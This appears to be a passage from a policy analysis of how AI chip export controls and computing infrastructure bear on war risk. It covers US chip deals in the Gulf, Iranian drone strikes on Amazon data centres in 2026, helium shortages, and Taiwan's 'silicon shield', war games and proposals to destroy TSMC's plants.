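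A few military exercises held soon after new controls are weak evidence that the controls prompted them, because such coincidences should be common. Suppose a researcher lists ten important controls between October 2022 and December 2026 and counts any exercise in the 30 days after one as a response. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 300 days, about a fifth of the total. If China held seven large exercises on dates that had nothing to do with chips, there would still be a 79% chance that at least one fell inside one of the periods.

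The order in which controls were introduced does not by itself show what caused them. China announced its export licensing rules for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, nine months after the American chip rules and three days after the Dutch ones. It could have been responding to either or both. Some controls also respond to an existing security dispute. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Two months later, China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses if they were for the armed forces or could strengthen them. The United States imposed its controls partly because officials were worried about China's military build-up, so a later increase in Chinese military strength would not show that the controls had caused it.

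The lack of a visible military response is weak evidence that chip controls have given China no motive for preventive war. Such a motive would probably affect war plans, stockpiles and arms orders long before it affected the number of military flights in a given month. Governments keep such plans secret. Historians learned how Japan's planners had weighed oil and ships in 1941 only because Japan lost the war and its records became available.

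## Data centres as bargaining chips and as targets

A government that can refuse export licences can also offer them as a reward. The United States did this in the Persian Gulf in 2025, and ten months later Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres there. The Gulf therefore provides evidence on whether chips can win allies without force and on what happens to computing sites once a war begins.

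### Chips in return for dropping China

From October 2023, American companies needed a licence to sell advanced accelerators to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where Emirati leaders presented plans for the UAE-US AI Campus, a 26-square-kilometre site whose data centres would draw up to 5 gigawatts. According to the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE would get Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in data centres in the United States.

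The Emirates had asked for this access for years. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the Trump administration agreed to treat the Emirates like a European country. The first phase of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. G42, an AI company that the Emirati national security adviser controls, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first chips had arrived (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

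The United States gained a large customer and a lot of promised investment, and it pushed out a Chinese competitor. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out Huawei hardware to get American chips, and calls this a "loyalty test". Al Otaiba said that the Emirates were "not hedging" and had committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over ten years, though that includes energy and manufacturing.

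The offer of chips probably persuaded the Emirates to side with the United States. The Emirates already hosted American troops and might have taken the American side anyway, but G42 still had Huawei equipment to remove, so military ties alone had not kept Chinese suppliers out. The chips could have this influence because Huawei had nothing as good to offer, and they will have less if Huawei catches up.

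Nobody threatened force, and China can respond to the loss of a customer with better or cheaper chips, so in that sense the bargain is peaceful competition. It also leaves the Emirates exposed to later demands, because its access still depends on licences, including under the American cloud-rental rule of November 2026. The Emirates has some protection because the chips already delivered are on its own territory.

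So far, both sides have received less than they announced. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes everything beyond the first phase as still only planned in October 2026. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity, but according to Mint, it had not signed a lease by September.

### When a cloud company cuts off a customer

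A state that relies on an American cloud company also worries that the company may stop serving it. In the best-known case, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denies that it suspended services to the court, but acknowledges that the sanctioned official was disconnected. The documented cut-off covers only Khan's account, much less than many commentators assumed. The court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

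Microsoft has also cut off services to part of a government when no sanctions required it to. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper also reported that the unit quickly moved the data elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Such a cut-off does little harm to a customer that another provider is willing to serve.

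These cases alarmed European governments, which run much of their administration on American cloud services. Microsoft had tried to reassure them in April 2025 by promising to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, though it could lose. In June one of its French executives told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities without France's consent. Europeans therefore worry about both powers that Farrell and Newman describe, the power to watch a network's users and the power to shut them out.

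So far, worried allies have responded by looking for other software and funding European providers. These efforts are slow and costly but far short of armed conflict, and they reduce what Washington could achieve by ordering a cut-off later. None of the cases involved a large AI cluster, which would be far harder to replace than an email account or stored recordings.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

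The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, according to Wired-Gov's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026), which summarises an analysis by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI's analysts regard the strikes as the first physical attack on a public cloud.

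Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that AWS said the strikes had damaged buildings and power supplies, and that water used to put out fires had caused further damage. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Customers elsewhere noticed little, because AWS divides its business into separate regions.

Each region contains at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres with their own power and internet connections. The zones lie within 100 kilometres of one another, close enough to exchange data almost instantly. If one fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. This works well against accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, two or more would fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. In a war the failures are not independent, because an attacker who can reach one zone can usually reach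 the others.

The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS lost one zone in Bahrain in March and a second in April, after which AWS's whole Bahrain region became unavailable. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then, as AWS had advised.

The dates of the later strikes on Bahrain are less certain. GZH's *Ataque iraniano atinge operação de nuvem da Amazon no Bahrein, diz jornal* (2026) records that Amazon announced a disruption caused by drones on 23 March, and that a strike followed on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry said that an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's facility but did not name the company. The Financial Times identified the facility as Amazon's, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks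 in the Iran war* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, dates the first attack on Bahrain to 30 April. This is probably a mix-up, since Thubron's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* gives 30 April as the date of AWS's last public update on the damage.

Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026) could not verify the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Egypt Independent reports the attack as fact and mentions satellite images of extensive damage. But the site had been badly damaged for months, so the images would prove a new strike only if they showed damage that earlier images did not.

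The same CNN report says that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them in this war, and that the United States had struck an Iranian one in response to Iran's attacks. It does not give the date or location of the American strike.

### Iran's stated reasons

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that Iran hit the Bahrain site on purpose, to find out what part such centres played in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Fars singled out Bahrain, which is a little odd because it was the one site that AWS said the drones had not hit directly. Fars may have been claiming a near miss as a success. The two direct hits in the Emirates on the same morning are better evidence that Iran was aiming at data centres.

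The US armed forces ran some of their work on AWS, and Kahn cites reports that this included using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments and identifying targets in Iran. It is not known whether the strikes interrupted any military work. Outsiders cannot tell which buildings hold military data, so an enemy can plausibly claim that any large cloud site is a military target.

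Iran later gave other motives for its threats and attacks. On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, and said it would destroy their facilities in retaliation for each further assassination in Iran. It also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Iran said the July attack was retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant, which explains the timing. It also cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence, which explains the choice of target.

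In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE. It showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location was not public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

Responsible Statecraft argues that the chip bargain made Gulf data centres into targets, because the Gulf states chose the American side and Washington then used the infrastructure for its military operations. This argument is much more convincing for G42 and Stargate UAE than for Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. According to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019, six years before Trump's visit. Iran also sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates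 and attacked refineries and tourist sites in the Gulf, so it hardly needed a chip agreement to strike. But G42 was one of only two non-American companies on a Revolutionary Guard target list, and Stargate UAE would not exist without the agreement.

### Repairs and a new plan for Abu Dhabi

More than six months after the first strikes, Mint counted over 130 disrupted AWS services in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored only five in each country. In September the company said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. AWS was replacing damaged equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

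The Emirates normally requires many organisations to keep their data in the country, but it let some of them move it abroad. Customers could therefore replace AWS's Gulf sites with AWS sites in Europe or the United States, though with slower connections and less control over their data. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) had reported the day after the strikes that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were exploring "digital embassies", which hold a state's data in another country under that state's own law.

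The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says that the Emirates is turning the 5-gigawatt campus into a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors for drones and missiles, and caverns in the northern mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the project's details under review for security. Both accounts can be true, because the first phase is going ahead at the original site and the changes mainly concern later phases.

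The National points out that when a data centre is spread over several sites, each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. A dispersed campus would therefore be less suited to training a leading model, but it could still serve millions of chatbot users, since each request needs only a few chips.

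The strikes have not ended the alignment. Amazon and Microsoft both said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. On 2 November the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Insurance is a bigger problem, because some insurers no longer want to cover data centres in the region.

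### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

The war also threatened chip production far from the fighting. Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, on 28 February, and QatarEnergy stopped production there. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that the Strait of Hormuz was also effectively closed to Western commercial shipping. Iran's own dependence on the strait had restrained it in the 1980s, but that dependence would have mattered much less if Iran closed the strait only to some ships.

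Qatar had produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. Chipmakers use the gas to cool wafers and lithography machines and to find tiny leaks in vacuum chambers, and no affordable gas does these jobs as well. Helium prices rose by 40% to 100%, and Tom's Hardware expected the shortage to affect chip factories within weeks.

Taiwan looked the most exposed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwanese chipmakers got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

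Yet there is no documented case of a large chipmaker stopping production for lack of helium. In April TSMC said it bought helium from several regions and had reserves, according to Daily Sabah's *TSMC net profit hits fresh record on 'extremely robust' AI demand* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that the company made a record profit in the third quarter. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any plant closing. The clearest sign of scarcity was at Polar Semiconductor, a small manufacturer in Minnesota, where one of three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

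Taiwan also burns imported natural gas to generate electricity. TSMC said in April that the government had secured enough gas to last at least until May and was looking for more. The company also expected some chemicals and gases to become more expensive (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). TSMC's profit margin shrank in the third quarter, but Focus Taiwan attributes this to its new 2-nanometre chips.

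Chipmakers needed helium, but they could buy it from countries other than Qatar. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July the main chipmaking economies of East Asia were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country. Chipmakers can also afford to pay double for helium because it is a tiny part of their costs, so other users may have gone short instead. Qatar's 88% share of Taiwan's imports therefore greatly overstated the damage a cut-off would do, much as Chile's share of the nitrate trade did in the First World War. It is not safe to assume the same of ASML's machines, because there is no other supplier.

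### Targets in a war about something else

The Gulf strikes do little to confirm mutual assured AI malfunction, the prediction that states would attack data centres to stop a rival's bid for dominance. The strikes hit data centres, but they differ in most other ways from the attacks it predicts.

| | The prediction | The Gulf in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation beforehand | Rivals at peace, racing to build advanced AI | A war already under way |
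| Attacker | A state afraid of falling behind in AI | Iran, which was not a contender in that race |
| Site | Clusters that train the most advanced models | Cloud sites serving banks, governments and the US military |
| Reason for attacking | To stop the project before it succeeds | Support for American forces; retaliation |
| Method | Spying and cyberattacks first, bombs last | Drones on the second day of the war |

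The threat to Stargate UAE comes closest to an attack motivated by fear of advanced AI, because the site is meant for developing or running it. But Iran made the threat as part of a campaign against American companies in the region, and its reported statements do not mention fear of what the cluster might produce. The strikes are more like the burning of oilfields and torpedoing of freighters in the First World War, which Ding and Dafoe describe, because one side wanted to destroy computing that had become useful to the other.

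The war does support one assumption behind the prediction, that a weaker state can do lasting damage to a stronger one's data centres. A few drones put two cloud regions largely out of use for over half a year. AI sites should be easier to hit because they are far larger. They should also be more expensive to lose, at $50 billion or more per gigawatt according to the estimate in Mint. An attacker doesn't need to reach the chips, because destroying some of the cooling units can take a whole data centre offline, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment.

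The war is much weaker evidence of whether such attacks would deter anyone. No AI project is known to have stopped because of them, and the main response so far has been to disperse and protect the sites, which would make a second attack harder. The war also cannot show how a government would respond to a peacetime attack on its data centres. The United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody can separate its response to the strikes on Amazon from the rest of the war.

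Geography and nuclear weapons limit the comparison further. Many of the Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, in small states without nuclear weapons. Iran was already at war and had little left to lose by hitting them. The most powerful American and Chinese clusters are deep inside nuclear-armed countries, and bombing one would start a war.

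## Taiwan: case studies, war games and expert judgement

TSMC's most advanced foundries are less than 200 kilometres from mainland China, on an island that China claims. They are about as exposed as the data centres in the Gulf and far harder to replace. *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Xi Jinping said reunification had to happen and nobody could stop the course of history, though he also spoke of seeking a peaceful way. Within hours, Taiwan detected about 30 Chinese military aircraft around the island.

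No states have ever fought over an advanced chip foundry, so the evidence consists of arguments, economic estimates and exercises in which officials act out a crisis. Analysts draw different conclusions from much the same facts about TSMC. Some think Taiwan's chip industry deters China from attacking, some think it makes an attack more attractive, and some attribute the deterrence to TSMC's foreign suppliers. Others think chips hardly matter to China's decision about whether to attack.

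### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. On this view, China would hold back because war would stop the flow of chips to its own factories, and the United States would defend the island because American companies need the same chips.

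China has a lot to lose in a war. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts China's chip imports at over $400 billion. A war would probably also stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

But American export controls have already taken away much of China's access to the chips that matter most for AI, and Taiwan is tightening its own rules. *Тайвань рассматривает ужесточение ограничений на продажу чипов для искусственного интеллекта в Китай* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy minister said in October that the government would add AI chips and servers to its export control list, which would make unlicensed shipments to China a crime, but gave no date. Each such rule leaves China with less to lose by attacking Taiwan.

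The American half of the argument has a loose precedent in oil. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022) cites a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which judged that the United States depends more on Taiwan's advanced chips than it once did on Middle Eastern oil. The United States went to war in 1991 after Iraq took Kuwait, but Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

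Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that any country would send troops purely for chips. In NOWnews' *台灣前線／楊光磊揭「矽盾」兩面刃*, he says Taiwan's position in the chain of islands off the Chinese coast gives its friends other reasons to help. He also says TSMC dislikes being called a shield because a shield is usually the first thing an enemy hits.

McCallion (2022), writing for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* that war is the wrong response to losing Taiwan's chips, because it would do far more damage than the loss. This is a good argument against fighting to get the chips back, but a weaker one against threatening to fight, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out.

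### Running a captured foundry

Pham and Scholten think proponents of the shield argument credit the wrong companies with protecting Taiwan. In their "silicon testudo", the protection comes from foreign suppliers, without which TSMC's plants are useless. They contrast this with Russia, which found other buyers for its energy after 2022 and kept fighting. TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu made the same case when he said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

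Even if Chinese troops reached TSMC's plants and found the buildings intact, which is a generous assumption, they might not be able to use the equipment inside. A US congressional commission, quoted by McCallion, expects that uncontrolled shutdowns during the fighting would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace.

The occupiers would next need the staff. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that American contingency plans could include evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers.

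DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reports on exercises that Taiwanese think tanks held in 2023 and 2024. According to its account, a blockade of more than three months could halt the plants because some chemicals and gases expire in storage. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so a captured foundry that lost its deliveries could, with luck, finish some of the chips already in production before its output collapsed.

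| What the foundry needs | Who provides it | What happens without it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Taiwan's grid, mostly on imported fuel | Machines stop abruptly and some are damaged | At once |
| Working lithography machines | ASML | ASML or TSMC may disable them remotely | At once, if the connection survives |
| Experienced engineers | TSMC | More faulty chips, or none | Days to weeks |
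| Spare parts and servicing | ASML; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States | Machines fail one after another | Weeks to months |
| Chemicals and gases | Largely Japan for the speciality chemicals | Stocks run out or expire | About three months |
| New machines and design software | ASML; mainly American software firms | The plant can repeat old designs but falls behind | Years |

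*Sources: McCallion, Pham and Scholten, and DIGITIMES for the dependencies and the three-month limit; the other times are rough estimates.*

Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. An attacker might cut the plants' connections first, and outsiders can't tell whether Chinese engineers could undo the damage. The remote switch would mainly stop the plants sooner, since a lack of parts and chemicals would stop them anyway. It also creates a risk in peacetime, because a hacker who got into the same channel could shut down the plants.

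The claim that China could not seize TSMC's plants and keep them running is about as well supported as a claim about a war that hasn't happened can be. But if the plants would be useless to China, that removes only one reason to invade. To deter an invasion, the suppliers would also have to punish China's own industry, for example by refusing to service the older Dutch machines in Chinese factories. Their governments would have to be willing to accept the resulting harm to their own countries.

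### Who would lose more

Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates in February of what a war over Taiwan would do to national output in its first year.

| Economy | Fall in GDP in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

*Source: Insurance Journal.*

An older RAND study, which McCallion cites, estimated that a year of severe war would cut China's GDP by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%. Its figure for China's loss is two or three times the estimate above, but China loses more than the United States in both.

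The figures for the other countries fit the testudo argument less well. South Korea and Japan would lose a larger share of GDP than China, and the EU, which includes the Netherlands and Germany, would lose about the same share as China. The countries that supply TSMC's machines and chemicals would therefore come under pressure to settle at least as soon as China would. Shares of GDP also don't measure how much each side cares about the outcome, and China probably cares more about Taiwan than the Netherlands does.

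Chips account for only part of these losses. A 2021 industry study, also cited in McCallion, estimated that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost them $42 billion in revenue and cost electronics makers $490 billion. If the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. These figures predate the AI boom and must now be too low, but McCallion is surely right that the chip losses are small next to the damage from a war between the two largest economies, or from sanctions like those on Russia. The chip losses are therefore unlikely to deter a Chinese leader who would accept all the other losses.

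### Chips as a temptation

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that the United States was 110 miles, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait, away from losing a two-generation lead in chips and falling perhaps two generations behind. Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese think tank, gave this fear some support in 2022 when she said that "we must seize TSMC". McCallion notes that she was describing what China should do if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia. Her remark therefore fits the worry that an embargo might provoke an attack better than the idea that China would start a war to get factories. Since she spoke as a think-tank economist, it is also poor evidence of what Xi intends.

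Chinese officials have denied wanting Taiwan for its chip factories. In December 2021 the website of China's Taiwan Affairs Office published an article saying that the pursuit of reunification was "definitely not for TSMC". A government planning to take the factories would say the same, but history supports the denial because, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry.

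A captured TSMC would also be nearly worthless, for the reasons in the table of inputs. McCallion adds that China keeps luring away Taiwanese engineers and paying for its own factories, which suggests that it doesn't expect to take TSMC by conquest soon. This argument is weaker, since a government could easily do these things while also planning an invasion.

China might also be tempted to attack Taiwan because a war could destroy TSMC's foundries, even if China captured none of them. American AI companies need TSMC more than Chinese ones do. CNAS (2026) quotes an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, saying that TSMC was reaching its capacity limits and had become a bottleneck. If the foundries were destroyed, China would lose chips that it mostly cannot buy, while the United States would lose the source of its lead in AI. A Chinese government that expected AI to decide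 future wars might find that outcome attractive, and would have a motive for preventive war if it also expected to fall further behind.

The importance of this motive is hard to judge, because no government would announce it and the same attack would also bring all the other harms, from lost trade to the risk of nuclear war.

McCallion worries that if the United States builds up its forces around Taiwan to deter an attack, China may decide to act before the build-up is complete, which would take years. He therefore prefers to ease tensions while other countries add chip factories. His argument holds only if China is already close to attacking, because a China content to wait would have no reason to act before the build-up was finished.

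### Sovereignty and military strength

CFR and McCallion both conclude that chips come a long way behind national unification in Beijing's priorities. CFR thinks that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. (CFR's subtitle denies that American reliance on Taiwanese chips makes war less likely, but the article itself concedes that Taiwan's dominance "acts as a brake to hostilities" by raising the cost.)

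McCallion presents a dilemma. If the loss of chips can deter China, China will wait until it makes its own. If China is willing to fight the United States for Taiwan, the loss of chips won't stop it. In the first half, he concedes more than he seems to want, because a China that waits ten years for its own chips has been deterred for ten years. In the second, he treats Chinese leaders as either fully determined or not determined at all, but a moderate additional loss could still sway an undecided leader.

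Past crises support the view that sovereignty and military strength matter more than chips. China shelled Taiwanese-held islands in the 1950s and fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. TSMC did not exist during the first crises and was a small company during the last one. China never invaded, and the best explanation is that it lacked the ships and faced the US Navy. People who credit chips with keeping the peace should be able to explain why it held for decades without them. The silicon shield may still help deter an invasion now that China has a much larger navy.

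### Control without an invasion

The network of suppliers protects Taiwan best against an invasion. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) describe a way China might get TSMC intact, which they consider unlikely but dangerous.

In their scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, along with the fuel for the power stations that serve the plants. Other ships and aircraft must stop in China for inspection. Insurers warn shippers off, food and fuel run down, and unemployment rises. By August TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the deal closes. At the depressed price the stake would cost about $153 billion, or $204 billion less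 than before the exercises. (TSMC is worth far more today, so both numbers would be larger.)

In this scenario the plants never stop running, so a cut-off would require ASML and the Japanese chemical companies to stop supplying factories whose chips their own countries still needed. Collins and Erickson doubt that these companies would do so, and think many American companies would also oppose a cut-off.

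| | Invasion | Blockade | Coerced purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plants | Probably damaged, then short of supplies | Run until fuel or chemicals run low | Keep running |
| Who can restore the chips | Nobody for years | China, by letting ships through | Nobody needs to |
| What the suppliers must do to punish China | Refuse to restart dead factories | Sanction China during a shortage | Shut down factories their own economies need |

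Pham and Scholten acknowledge that China might choose a blockade or another measure short of invasion, but argue that the network can deter those too if governments make clear in advance which acts will bring retaliation and which reversals will end it. That condition is demanding, because China could tighten an inspection regime a little each week, so that no single step looked serious enough to justify shutting down the world's chip supply.

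A forced purchase of TSMC would also cause problems for China. Collins and Erickson suggest that Taiwan take a "golden share" in the company, which would let the government veto any buyer. American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei, so American courts and regulators could contest a sale made under military pressure. TSMC's staff could also quietly do their jobs badly, because it is harder to force people to do difficult work well than to stop them from doing something.

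In a survey that CSIS published in January 2024, most of the American and Taiwanese experts thought China could quarantine or blockade Taiwan. Only about a quarter of the Americans, and fewer of the Taiwanese, thought it could invade successfully. The questions were about military capability, so the answers don't show how much weight those experts give to chips.

### RAND's exercise

Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, asked Americans from the executive branch, Congress and companies that rely on chips to respond to a simulated chip crisis over Taiwan. The RAND organisers separated the three groups and played every other country themselves, including China and Taiwan.

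The scenario begins in 2025, when China demands unification and starts inspecting all ships and aircraft that enter or leave Taiwan. It also forbids Taiwan to export advanced chips to the United States. The organisers used two versions of what happens next.

In the peaceful version, Taiwan agrees to unify after a year of debate. China gets the foundries in working order, and its share of the world's advanced logic chips, which the exercise defined as anything below 22 nanometres, rises from 2% to 43%. Skilled workers begin to leave. The government teams wanted to act strongly at once, for example by withholding American designs. The industry team wanted to carry on as usual because it thought hasty action by Washington was a bigger danger to business than Chinese ownership of TSMC. It also wanted a stable workforce in Taiwan, so it opposed making it easier for Taiwanese engineers to emigrate.

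In the contested version, Taiwan refuses both to unify and to fight. It stops exporting advanced chips to everyone, hoping to appease China without singling out the United States. After the players responded, the organisers had China cut Taiwan's fuel until all chip production stopped. At that point the industry team asked for government help and was even willing to let Washington ration the remaining chips. Players proposed stockpiling and recycling, but neither would have worked because companies design advanced chips for particular products. Many players had not known how dependent the United States was, and the officials' first response was to ask for more analysis.

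Martin and colleagues concluded that the United States had only bad choices: to accept China's terms, to endure years of economic depression while building new factories, or to go to war. The exercise could not test how attractive war would look, because the design excluded it. (One chapter nevertheless lists breaking the quarantine by force among the players' options.)

The industry team's behaviour is the most useful result because the organisers did not script it. It supports Collins and Erickson's fear that companies would keep supplying a TSMC under Chinese control. The organisers wrote the crash in chip supply into the scenario, so it is not a finding.

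### A game with a Chinese team

CNAS ran an online game in April 2021 with 30 participants from government, industry and civil society. *When the Chips Are Down* (CNAS, 2022) describes three teams, for the United States, China and Taiwan, each with its own objectives. In the opening scenario, set in January 2025, corrupted code stopped three TSMC plants for two months, and nobody knew whether a hacker or a software fault was to blame. The teams then chose diplomatic, military, economic and other actions over four one-year turns. After each turn, the organisers decided which actions had worked, using a simple model that tracked chip output, demand, technology, the health of companies and public opinion.

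The Chinese team tried to gain influence over Taiwan's chip industry through pressure and inducements. Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* quotes the report on one of the team's tools, conditional access to Chinese markets and finance. The Taiwanese team tried to strengthen the silicon shield by making China more dependent on TSMC and giving European countries a stake in the industry. This put it at odds with the American team over where to make chips. Neither team could stop the coercion alone, and CNAS concluded that China could exploit their disagreement.

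This game shows that a group of informed people, asked to pursue Taiwan's interests, wanted to increase China's dependence on TSMC. But CNAS ran the game only once, and with different players the Taiwanese team might have chosen to move factories to America instead. The absence of war in the game means very little, because CNAS set out to study what China could do short of war.

### Blockade games and the power supply

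CSIS ran a more ambitious study, using 26 games to examine the different forms a Chinese blockade could take (Small Wars Journal, 2025). According to CSIS's *Report Launch*, the organisers calculated each week how many ships were willing to sail, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's energy supply. The players then made their next decisions. When teams could choose their own level of violence, some games became very violent and others ended with a way out of the conflict. Running many games can show which assumptions change the result, although all 26 could share the same mistake.

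Taiwan's chip production is vulnerable to a blockade because the island can store only about two weeks' worth of its imported gas. FDD, a Washington think tank, held an exercise called "Energy Siege" (FDD 2025) in which cyberattacks and official obstruction gradually escalated into a quarantine of fuel. The gas shortage halved the grid's capacity, and the players had to choose between powering public services and powering the chip plants. A blockade could therefore stop TSMC within weeks, well before the chemicals expired, without any attack on the factories.

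A war game can reveal an option that nobody had considered, or show that officials and companies want different things. Researchers cannot estimate the probability of war from a game, because the players know that nobody will die, and Americans playing China may do what Americans expect China to do.

### The broken nest

Some Americans would keep China from ever getting the foundries. McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They think the United States might lose a war for Taiwan and should not risk one, so they want a punishment that needs no American troops, one that would leave China poorer even if it conquered the island. Swarajya notes a further suggestion, that Taiwan prepare missiles to hit Chinese chip plants such as SMIC's in Shanghai.

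The idea has supporters in Washington. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, has backed it, according to CFR. Data Center Dynamics quotes Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later chose for a senior Pentagon post, as saying in 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". The congressman Seth Moulton also mentioned blowing up TSMC that year, but a fuller quotation in Liberty Times shows that he offered it as an example and not necessarily as the best strategy.

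Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, objected, saying that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News). Taiwan would be threatening to destroy an industry that, according to Infobae, makes up about 21% of its GDP, at the moment it most needed money and weapons. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that the Taiwanese army needs advanced chips for its missiles.

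The threat is also hard to believe. Once Chinese troops had landed, deterrence would have failed, and blowing up the plants would only leave the survivors poorer. McKinney and Harris could answer that Taiwan should arrange the destruction in advance so that nobody could call it off, but the plants might then be destroyed by mistake, or during a clash that was not an invasion.

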